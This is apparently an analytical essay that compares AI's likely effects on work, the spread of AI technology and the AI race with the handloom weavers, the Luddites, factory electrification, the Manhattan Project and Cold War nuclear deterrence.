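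### The handloom weavers

Machines made the handloom weavers prosperous before ruining them. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795 it took 300. More yarn meant more work for weavers, who still wove by hand, mostly at home. By one account, weavers in these years worked four days a week and earned 40 shillings.

In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson report that handloom weavers' average pay fell from 240 old pence (£1) a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. Cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence a week throughout this period. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

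Some of this evidence needs care, because weavers were paid by the piece, so their incomes varied with hours and skill, and some witnesses were petitioning Parliament for help and had a reason to exaggerate. The trend also depends on the starting date. According to Crafts, weavers earned 75 pence a week in 1770, 276 pence at the peak in 1805, and 75 pence again in 1830, by which time the trade had grown from fewer than 40,000 people to about 240,000. A comparison that starts in 1806 shows the collapse in pay but leaves out the rise that came before it.

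*What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a May 2026 summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's work from an MIT research group they direct, attributes the collapse in handloom weavers' pay to the spread of the power loom between 1800 and 1820. The two economists' own figures suggest that this is too simple. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, when factories employed 11,000 weavers and another 240,000 worked by hand. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and people kept joining the trade while pay fell, so overcrowding probably caused much of the early decline. The power loom became a far stronger competitor in the 1820s. By the middle of that decade it worked up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, and handloom weavers' pay never recovered.

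The weavers' distress may have changed the mind of David Ricardo, a founder of modern economics and a member of Parliament. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* conceding that it could harm workers. In a letter that year, he wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, "there would be no demand for labor".

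### The Luddites

The Luddites turned to force in the 1810s, breaking machines. Many were skilled men who had served seven-year apprenticeships, such as the croppers who finished cloth in Yorkshire. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking a capital offence.

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* treats the Luddites' defeat as a precedent. Far more people gained from cheap cloth than lost their trade, and the article predicts the same for AI, since most people would rather have cheaper legal advice than protect junior lawyers. But the Luddites never numbered more than a few thousand, and fewer than one British man in ten could vote for the Parliament that passed the laws against them. Soldiers and an unrepresentative legislature helped defeat them, and it is hard to tell how they would have done without either.

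It is also unclear what would have counted as success for the machine-breakers. Schneider and Vipond cite research by Alessandro Nuvolari, who argues that the machine-breakers mainly wanted to steer employers away from machines that replaced skill and required factory discipline, and had no general objection to machinery. If Nuvolari is right, the growth of industry doesn't show that their aims were hopeless, because industry might have grown with different machines.

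### The institutions and their dates

During the 19th century, Parliament changed most of the rules under which these people worked. The table lists the main changes. It also covers American slavery, on which British mills depended for raw cotton.

| Institution | What changed, and when | Evidence on wages or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unions | Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned workers from combining. Parliament repealed them in 1824, restricted strikes again in 1825 and gave unions secure legal status in 1871 | Cotton factory pay stayed near 120 pence a week under the ban, from 1806 to 1820. The timing fits, but nobody has isolated the effect in these figures |
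| Poor Law | Parishes supported the poor under a law of 1601. A new law of 1834 tried to limit help for the able-bodied to the workhouse | Allen notes that payments under the old law kept men in the countryside, which would have reduced competition for jobs in towns |
| Factory Acts | An Act of 1833 limited child labour in textile mills and created inspectors. An Act of 1847 set a ten-hour day for women and young people | Direct evidence on hours and child labour, little on wages |
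| Right to vote | Reforms in 1832 mainly helped middle-class men. Many urban workers gained the vote in 1867, many rural workers in 1884, and nearly all men and many women in 1918 | Average real wages started rising before most workers could vote |
| Free trade in grain | The Corn Law of 1815 kept out cheap foreign grain. Parliament voted to repeal it in 1846 | Cheaper food raises real wages directly, but historians disagree about how much this mattered |
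| Public schooling | An Act of 1870 created local boards to provide schools in England and Wales. Attendance became compulsory in 1880 | Allen finds little increase in schooling or literacy during the Industrial Revolution, so schooling did not end the pause |
| Slave-grown cotton | The American cotton crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821. The United States abolished slavery in 1865 | A clear link to the growth of the mills, but not to British wages |

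The most direct link to wages is the price of food. Some historians argue that the Corn Laws kept real wages from rising until their repeal, and that cheap American grain raised wages after 1870. Allen accepts that imported grain helped but thinks wages would have risen anyway, and suggests that the Corn Laws may have been "just incidental".

The Factory Acts have the clearest link to working conditions, because they regulated them. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* describes the 1833 Act as arguably one of the world's first enforceable sets of rules on child labour in factories. Acemoglu and Johnson write that by the later 19th century, British factories had shorter hours and no longer employed very young children. Higher wages alone did not make the industrial towns fit to live in. In parts of Manchester, 33 privies served 7,095 people. Conditions in cities may have kept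 worsening until the 1850s, well after average wages had begun to rise.

The list of institutions includes slavery because an institution can help a technology succeed and still be monstrous. British imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million pounds a year in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s, and enslaved people in the American South grew much of it. None of the wage series include them. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that several economic historians of the period write about the supply of American cotton without mentioning slavery. Anyone who claims that industrialization made everybody richer also leaves out enslaved people, at least for the years before 1865.

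### Whether workers' power raised wages

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new technology benefits workers only under two conditions. The first is that it makes employers want more workers. Higher output per worker does not guarantee this, since a factory that replaces nine of its ten workers with machines may produce far more per worker without needing to hire anyone. Technology raises the demand for labour when it creates new tasks, as railways and heavy industry did in design, repair and clerical work. Acemoglu and Johnson think such tasks became widespread only after about 1850.

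The other condition is that workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. In early industrial Britain, the combination laws barred workers from bargaining together. The government did not enforce these laws against employers, and factory owners in the same area agreed not to hire people who had quit one another's mills. Pay in the cotton factories barely changed, although the mills were among the most productive workplaces in the country. After the middle of the nineteenth century, more workers got the vote, unions could negotiate, and wages grew along with profits.

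Acemoglu and Johnson's evidence that weavers' pay collapsed is much stronger than their evidence that workers' lack of power kept wages down. Unions, votes, railways and cheap food all arrived within a few decades of one another, so timing alone can't separate their effects. A comparison of similar workers with and without a union would help, but the paper doesn't contain one. The claim that owners kept the gains in cotton is also uncertain. Some made fortunes, but Acemoglu and Johnson concede that no complete series on profits exists. Allen cites business records that imply a return of 9 to 13 per cent a year on capital in the industry in the late 18th and early 19th centuries. That is a good return, but low enough to suggest that competition passed much of the gain on to people who bought cloth.

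Allen's own explanation of the pause does not involve power at all. It runs like this:

1. After 1800 the new inventions raised productivity across the economy, and with it the demand for capital, including housing and infrastructure for the growing towns.
2. Capital could not easily take the place of labour. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution at about 0.2, which means that if wages rose by 10 per cent relative to the cost of capital, employers would use only about 2 per cent more capital per worker.
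3. Capital was therefore scarce, and its return rose from about 10 per cent a year to more than 20.
4. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, while workers on average saved nothing, so higher profits led to more investment.
5. By the middle of the century, the stock of capital had caught up with the technology. From then on, rising productivity raised wages.

Allen built this into a mathematical model of the economy, which reproduced both the pause and its end. When he removed population growth from the model, wages rose with output from the start, because the country no longer had to equip so many new workers. But the population grew just as fast after 1860 and wages rose anyway, so population growth alone could not have caused the pause.

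A model that leaves out unions can fit the data even if unions affected wages. Allen's model assumes that competition sets each wage at the value of what one more worker produces, so bargaining power cannot affect wages in it. The model also explains a large fall in labour's share of income that, according to Crafts, did not happen. It fits less well after 1860, when unions and working-class voters were gaining influence, although Allen attributes the poorer fit to the growth of foreign trade and investment.

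Crafts's evidence on new tasks also casts doubt on Acemoglu and Johnson's dates. The number of lower-middle-class families grew from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6 to 15.4 per cent of all families. New kinds of jobs were therefore appearing in large numbers during the pause, even if displaced weavers rarely got them.

On balance, the order of events suggests that wages began to rise because of productivity, capital and new work. By Allen's figures, real wages grew by 0.86 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860, when most working men had no vote and unions had little legal protection. Workers' power may have mattered more between 1860 and 1900, when real wages grew by 1.61 per cent a year and output per worker by only 1.03 per cent, though cheap grain also arrived in those years. An optimist therefore has some grounds to argue that average wages would eventually have risen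 without the reforms. The same argument is much less plausible for child labour, because mill owners could have stopped employing young children before 1833 and many did not.

### What the pessimistic version leaves out

Pessimists who expect AI to bring another Engels' pause also leave out institutions. O'Connor points out that early industrial Britain had no universal suffrage, no legal trade unions and no modern welfare state, and finds it hard to see why wages should follow the same course today. A British translator who loses work to AI in 2026 can vote, join a union, claim benefits and see a doctor for free, whereas a handloom weaver in 1820 could not vote or legally join a union to bargain over pay, and could turn only to the parish for help.

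The economic historian Niall Kishtainy (2025) makes a similar point in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. He argues that governments now have policy tools they lacked in the early 19th century and can use them, if they have the will, to influence how a technology affects workers. Transformer adds that AI threatens lawyers, doctors and other professionals, who have far more influence over politics and the media than textile workers had.

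This is a good reason to doubt that history will repeat itself, but it doesn't show that workers are safe. Acemoglu and Johnson observe that the real wages of less educated workers in the United States have fallen significantly since 1980. Those workers already had votes, legal unions and social insurance. Only about one American employee in ten now belongs to a union, so the legal right to bargain does little for most of them. In countries that ban independent unions or hold no free elections, workers' position is more like that of the weavers.

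### If AI replaced most labour

Several of the 19th-century institutions worked because employers needed workers. A strike threatens an employer only if it can't easily do without the strikers. Rules on hours and safety protect people who have jobs. Schooling raises pay if there is work that educated people do better or more cheaply than machines. Unions, workplace rules and schooling could all help while AI replaces only some tasks, and unions could also bargain over how employers use AI to monitor staff. None of them would provide an income to people whose labour no employer wanted.

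In Allen's account, investment ended the pause by raising wages, because each new factory, railway and street of houses needed more workers. This process would also fail if AI could do any job that a person can do. Extra investment could then go into more AI, and no employer would pay a person more than the AI would cost. Ricardo described this case in his letter. The later growth of British wages is not evidence against it, because Victorian machines never came close to doing all the work.

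The vote and the welfare state would weaken less, since neither requires a person to be useful to an employer. The economist Anton Korinek told Knowable Magazine that AI able to perform any cognitive task could displace workers widely and sharply lower wages unless governments intervened. In the short term he suggests training people for work that depends on human connection, such as childcare and psychotherapy, and later perhaps a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The nearest 19th-century counterpart is the Poor Law, which provided meagre relief and became harsher when Parliament changed it in 1834, when very few of the poor could vote. A government that now pays for benefits by taxing wages would have to tax profits or capital instead. Cheap goods, the modern equivalent of cheap grain, would let people buy more with those payments.

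Kishtainy doubts that replacement on this scale is near, because so much work is physical, such as cutting hair or soothing a crying toddler. The evidence on jobs in 2026 is mixed. The Economist measured disruption by the share of employment shifting between industries or occupations. It found that in an earlier era, which many people remember for its rising wages, that share was at times more than twice as high as today. But in Engelsberg Ideas' *The real risk of AI* (2026), an interview about her book on automation, O'Connor said that AI was already disrupting software and translation. She had also visited a new Amazon warehouse that was becoming highly automated, hoping that robots were taking over work that had made people feel like robots.

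Workers in a few trades can suffer severe losses even when overall disruption is low. Between 1806 and 1820, average real wages in Britain were roughly flat, but handloom weavers' real wages fell by more than half.

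## Electricity and the slow spread of new technology

Power looms took decades to displace handlooms, and some people who study AI expect it to spread at a similar pace. Their favourite precedent is electricity. Economists call it a general-purpose technology, meaning one that has many uses, keeps improving and makes other inventions more useful. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but productivity in American factories did not surge until the 1920s.

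The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case of this kind. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of April 2025, argue that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They expect slow effects even if AI's capabilities keep improving quickly, because a capability has to pass through several stages before it changes an economy. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, separates them roughly like this:

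1. Researchers develop a capability, such as large language models.
2. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor.
3. Early adopters find uses for the products, as when individuals build simple apps with AI.
4. People and organizations adapt the way they work, and governments may have to change laws.

Each stage has its own speed limit, so a leap in the first need not hurry the fourth.

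### Why factories waited

The economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, or electric generator, to explain why computers seemed to have done so little for productivity by the late 1980s. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) develops the comparison. The figures below come from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, except for the last column, which uses data from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*.

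| Year | Electric share of power driving US factory machinery | Output per hour of factory work (1879 = 100) | Share of electric motor power that ran on purchased electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | 127 | No figure |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 37% |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 36% |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 57% |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 64% |

Between 1899 and 1919 the share of factory machinery driven by electricity rose from a twentieth to more than half, but output per hour rose by only 28 per cent. Most of the gain came in the next ten years, when output per hour rose by 72 per cent.

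Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains the gap by describing how factories used their power. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long steel shafts under the ceiling of every floor, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and all the shafts turned all day, however few machines were running. Electricity changed this arrangement in three steps:

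1. Owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts.
2. They divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. This typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal.
3. They gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts.

The second step saved little money, because energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of production, and saving a quarter of that cut total costs by less than 1 per cent. The third step was worth much more, because machines could now stand in the order in which the work passed between them, overhead cranes could move materials, and factories could spread out on a single storey. In 1901 an engineer who had collected manufacturers' reports said that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

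Factory owners could therefore have known about the larger gain two decades before it showed up in national figures. David and Wright argue that owners waited mainly because their old factories still worked. Tearing down a serviceable building to save on belts and handling did not pay. When firms built new plants in the 1920s, they could design them around electric motors, though one shoe factory in Maine kept its shafts until 1962.

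### What else set the pace

Institutions both slowed and sped up the spread of electricity. The simplest version of the analogy, that electricity took forty years to spread and so AI will too, overlooks this by treating the delay as a property of the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan are more careful, and stress that institutions shape the path a technology takes.

| What set the pace | Effect on electrification in the United States | Position of AI |
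|---|---|---|
| Utility franchises and rate regulation | Early utilities answered to town governments. From 1907 states began to regulate them as territorial monopolies, which helped them build regional networks. The real price of their power fell substantially during the 1910s | Developers can sell a model over the internet without a local franchise, though their data centres need local permission and power |
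| Credit | Holding companies raised capital for the networks, and a good climate for investment in the 1920s paid for new factories | A firm can start using AI with far less capital than a new factory needs |
| Fire and technical standards | Insurers and engineers agreed on a National Electrical Code in 1897. Many factories paid lower fire-insurance premiums once they had no belt holes through which fire could spread | Malpractice law and professional codes restrict how doctors use AI. Few settled rules cover work that an agent does alone |
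| Trained people | In the 1890s most engineers advised against a separate motor for any but the largest machines. By 1904 most observers expected it to prevail for nearly all large tools. High schools supplied workers who could learn new routines | Anyone can put a question to a chatbot, but redesigning a bank's work around AI takes expertise |
| Immigration law | War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe. Real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which pushed firms to use labour better | No close counterpart |
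| Public rural electrification | From 1935 a federal agency lent money to build lines to farms | Most people in rich countries already have a connection and a device |

A lack of utilities cannot explain the whole delay. In 1909, nearly two-thirds of the electric motor power in factories ran on electricity the factories generated themselves, so a large manufacturer didn't have to wait for a power company. But between 1909 and 1919, the motor power running on purchased electricity grew more than fivefold, while the motor power running on self-generated electricity only slightly more than doubled. Cheap power from regional networks probably mattered most to firms too small to run their own generators.

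Britain built its electricity network late. It had many small suppliers, and large regional networks were rare until Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926. Most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, according to David and Wright, British manufacturing had electrified about as fully as American manufacturing. British firms caught up quickly partly because they could install a mature technology without repeating the Americans' mistakes.

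The grid did not bring Britain a productivity boom as large as America's. Total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital together, grew by 1.9 per cent a year in British manufacturing between 1924 and 1937, compared with more than 5 per cent a year in the United States in the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that schooling accounts for some of the difference. American high schools were expanding, while British apprenticeships were declining and new forms of technical schooling did not replace them. But Britain also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency for much of the 1920s, so the comparison can't show how much schooling mattered.

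American farms provide a cleaner test, because the equipment that served towns would have worked on farms too. Private utilities saw little profit in running miles of wire to a few scattered customers. When the government set up the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935, only about one farm in ten had mains electricity, compared with most homes in towns. The agency lent money at low interest, largely to cooperatives that the farmers owned. About a third of farms had electricity by 1940, and more than nine in ten by the mid-1950s.

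During the 1920s, the share of American farms with electricity rose by less than one percentage point a year. At that rate, it would not have reached its 1940 level until the late 1950s. This comparison overstates the effect of the Rural Electrification Administration, because technologies often spread faster after a slow start and the economy was also recovering from the Depression. Still, it seems reasonable to guess that the agency brought electricity to many farms around ten years sooner. Ten years is a large share of the delay that people cite when they use electricity as a precedent for AI.

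David himself did not think the history of the dynamo could predict how fast computers would spread. In 1999 he and Wright wrote that this depended on business decisions and public policies that people had yet to make. They did think the history justified patience, because it was still too early to be disappointed that computers had not brought a sustained surge in productivity. They also worried that economists had stretched the idea of a general-purpose technology, with lists that ran from the waterwheel to the laser. The average delay for such technologies therefore depends on which list is used.

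### Which delays AI can skip

AI runs on networks, phones and computers that people already have. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that companies can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people almost at once. But they argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because diffusion depends on how many people use the capability, for how long and for what. They think instant access has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, although it feels much faster. In the 1990s, computers were expensive enough that people could put off deciding about the internet for years, whereas now they have to decide about each new use of AI as soon as they hear of it.

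Whether "slightly" is right depends on the use. A farming family with a new connection could switch on a lamp the same evening, but a factory had to be rebuilt before its owner got most of the benefit. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a letter from the tax office is like the family. A hospital is more like the factory, because it has to change how it handles records, staffing and responsibility for mistakes before AI can do much of its work. Some organizations hardly change at all. The guide's example is American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

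Adopting AI without reorganizing the work can also save a business far more than replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved a factory. That swap saved little because energy was such a small part of a factory's costs, while wages and fees are a large part of the costs of many businesses. If a translation agency spends half its budget on translators and AI halves that bill, its total costs fall by a quarter.

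An electric motor could not help anyone redesign a factory, but an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records and draft the new procedures. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that many limits lie outside the AI system, so the system can't remove them by improving itself. This is persuasive for medical trials, which need patients and time, and for laws that require a human signature. It is less persuasive for the technical work of fitting AI into a business, since AI does more of that work as it improves.

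### Capability, adoption and economic effect in 2026

Of the three, capability has grown fastest. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

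Kapoor and Narayanan say in their guide that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they never predicted that capabilities would stall. This is fair for most benchmarks. Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics were wrong about capability, but not necessarily about the economy. Freelance projects are an unusual case, because a client already writes a brief, sends it over the internet to a stranger and checks the result, so replacing the stranger with an agent takes little reorganization. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan were "extremely skeptical" that agents could be drop-in replacements for human workers. The jump from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent counts against them for this kind of work.

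The index does not show that clients have switched. Fable 5.2 still failed on nearly three projects in five, and a client who can't tell the good results from the bad has to pay someone who can. The index could later be a good test of the slow-diffusion argument. If agents succeed on almost every project and clients still mostly hire people several years later, that will show that habit and institutions slow adoption as much as Kapoor and Narayanan believe.

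The evidence on adoption is mixed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but the AI as Normal Technology guide points out that it apparently had only 200 million a year later. More than a billion people now use some kind of AI. In American Medical Association surveys, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called adoption "surprisingly slow", although The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026) notes that technology leaders have products to sell.

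The guide reports that almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. Their use rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically. This supports the claim that access alone doesn't produce use. It also shows how quickly a company can remove some obstacles, since a change to one product reached every user, whereas each factory owner had to rebuild their own factory.

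Science has adopted AI quickly, and the results fit part of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, that AI often speeds up work that was not the bottleneck. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, nearly half of whom used AI every day. The scientists said it saved them almost seven hours a week on average. But 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

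Economic effects are harder to find. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observations that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the economist Charles Jones accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly but expects only a modest effect on economic growth for a decade or two.

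In 1919, electricity drove half the machinery in American factories, but there was no sign of a surge in productivity. Output per hour then rose by 72 per cent in ten years. Weak effects from AI in 2026 therefore give little reason for comfort or disappointment. One would expect them if AI's impact will be slow, but also if firms are about to finish reorganizing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself recursively.

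Their argument for slow change also applies only to uses that require organizations to adapt. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, an attacker can use a new capability to cause harm without waiting for that adaptation. A hospital may need years to reorganize its work around AI, but a criminal can use the same model to attack the hospital's computers on the day the model is released.

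## The Manhattan Project and the nuclear arms race

A government can build a weapon without waiting for hospitals and offices to reorganize. The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project, which became known as the Manhattan Project, in the summer of 1942, and American aircraft dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945. Some people conclude that a state should build advanced AI in a similar crash programme. Others draw on the decades that followed to argue that rival states can avoid a war over AI, as the United States and the Soviet Union avoided a nuclear war.

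### The call for a crash programme

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give AI supplies top priority in defence orders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the recommendation as part of a growing American belief that such a race is already under way.

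The Trump administration has used the comparison more loosely. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research using the data and computers of federal laboratories. His executive order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that such comparisons make any restraint on AI companies look unpatriotic.

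### How the bomb project worked

The federal government owned the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the uranium and plutonium they produced, and the bombs. The War Department hid the cost in the Army's budget, and only a few congressional leaders knew what the money was for. The project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. In its most expensive year, it took only around 0.4 per cent of national output.

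Private companies built and ran the plants, but they did not sell the bombs. DuPont, which had a reputation for profiteering in the First World War, built Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Other contractors took larger fixed fees, but none stood to earn more if the Army used more bombs.

The Army told most workers only what they needed for their own jobs. This kept the project out of the newspapers but did not stop Soviet spies. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, infers that even an AI project as secure as the Los Alamos weapons laboratory would leak its key ideas. Rivals would stay close behind, so a project that left its safety work until it was nearly finished would have very little time for it.

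In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which transferred the Manhattan Project's plants and weapons research from the Army to a commission of five civilians. The act also kept fissile material in government ownership and barred patents on atomic weapons.

The US-China commission's proposal includes government funding, as the Manhattan Project did, but not public ownership, since the money would go to companies that own their models and sell access to them. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Spencer Ackerman argues that the state should take them over. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. Adam Thierer had already rejected nationalization in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central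 management or state ownership in the name of safety, jobs or sharing the wealth.

The Americans believed they were racing Germany, but in 1942 German officials had decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb. American investigators found this out only in late 1944. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, and that an American crash programme could provoke it to start. They add that the winner might lose control of the AI it had built, a danger the bomb makers did not face.

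### Tooze's objection

In *AI Is Not the New “Manhattan Project”* (2026), a Financial Times column that Al Bayan carried in Arabic, the economic historian Adam Tooze argues that the two efforts have different political economies. He describes the bomb project as a model of state industrial policy that opened an era of government-funded research at large universities. AI grew out of search engines and advertising algorithms, after research spending had shifted from the state to companies. Technology firms first paid for it with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race became more expensive. In his view, the leading figures are therefore businesspeople with enormous conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of existential risk, many people suspect them of seeking regulation that would protect their market position.

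In *Against historic normalization*, a newsletter post of 3 October 2026, Tooze adds a point he credits to a colleague, Esteban Actis: winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Actis goes further and writes that stopping the AI boom in 2026 would bring down the American economy, and that nobody therefore has any incentive to slow it down.

The first half of this is right. Roosevelt could have closed the project with an order, no shareholder would have lost a fortune, and the workers would have found other war work. The sums in AI are much larger. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* cites a Stanford estimate that private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than twenty-three times the Chinese figure. That is about 0.9 per cent of American output, twice the bomb project's share in its peak year. The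 estimate leaves out most of what Google, Microsoft and Amazon spend on their own data centres, because it mainly counts investment in AI companies.

On 27 January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Investors were only wondering whether AI companies would need fewer chips than expected, and a government order to stop would presumably make share prices fall much further.

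Actis's claim about the whole economy is less certain, and depends on what governments ban. If they banned all AI services, OpenAI and Anthropic would have little left to sell, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon made large profits from advertising, software and cloud computing before chatbots existed. If they banned only the training of more powerful models, all these companies could keep selling their existing models and would save the cost of training new ones. Their shares would still fall, because investors have paid for growth. But a crash in technology shares need not ruin a country. The Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, yet the American recession of 2001 was mild. A fall in AI shares could do more damage because of the borrowing behind the boom.

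The best reply to Tooze is that in February 1942, during the same war, the US government halted the production of civilian cars, one of the country's largest industries. The carmakers survived because the government bought tanks and aircraft engines from them instead. A state can therefore stop a profitable private business if it replaces the income and the public accepts that there is an emergency. For AI, it could buy out investors or pay the companies to work on computer security. This would be expensive, but governments have spent more in wartime.

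Public ownership also made the bomb project easier to stop, but the government continued it. By the end of 1944 the Americans knew that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for that reason, but nearly everyone else stayed. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb to continue, although the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers had opposed a crash effort. Private interests grew later. Tooze cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion (in 1990s dollars) on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996, and says that contractors, who received much of it, worked hard to keep Washington on alert.

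Tooze has therefore found an obstacle to stopping AI that did not exist in 1944. Removing it, as Ackerman wants, would leave the rivalry between states, which was enough to keep the nuclear programme going. Researchers would not necessarily gain more say either. According to a Hoover Institution working paper (2026), the pioneer who might have been AI's Oppenheimer "sold out cheaply to Google" and lost his autonomy. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, worked for the Army, and the Atomic Energy Commission took away his security clearance in 1954 after he opposed the crash programme for the hydrogen bomb.

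### What nuclear deterrence rested on

The usual short explanation for why nobody started a nuclear war during the Cold War is that both sides would have been destroyed. This deterrence required forces that could survive a surprise attack and leaders who could control them. Hotlines and treaties then reduced the chance of a mistake. Most of these institutions came more than ten years after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

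| Enabling institution | When it arrived | Position of the United States and China on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forces able to survive a first strike | The first American submarine armed with long-range nuclear missiles went on patrol in November 1960. Comparable Soviet submarines followed in the late 1960s | Both have such nuclear forces. Neither can count on its AI projects surviving an attack |
| Command systems | In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe | In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Companies decide when to release AI models |
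| Hotline | August 1963 | The two countries have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a defence line since 2008 |
| Arms treaties | A partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, then limits on missiles and missile defences in 1972 | No counterpart that limits the most capable AI |
| Agreed satellite monitoring | In 1972 each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its missiles from them | Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what the models inside it are doing |

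Several near misses preceded the hotline. In October 1960 an American radar station in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a missile attack. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a single switch may have prevented one from exploding. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sometimes waited hours for each other's messages. Meanwhile, American ships were dropping practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

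The later institutions did not end the false alarms. In 1979 a training programme caused American warning screens to show a Soviet attack, and in 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported incoming American missiles. Officers on both sides had enough time and good judgment to doubt the warnings.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts the absence of nuclear war since 1945 as an unequivocal success, though he says the risk remains. This record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since the first Soviet test, the chance of avoiding it for all 77 years would have been about 46 per cent (0.99^77). At 3 per cent a year, it would still have been nearly 10 per cent. Fairly dangerous arrangements could therefore easily have produced the same history. Rendall and colleagues think that deterrence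 is almost certain to fail in the long run, and that its success so far has made governments complacent.

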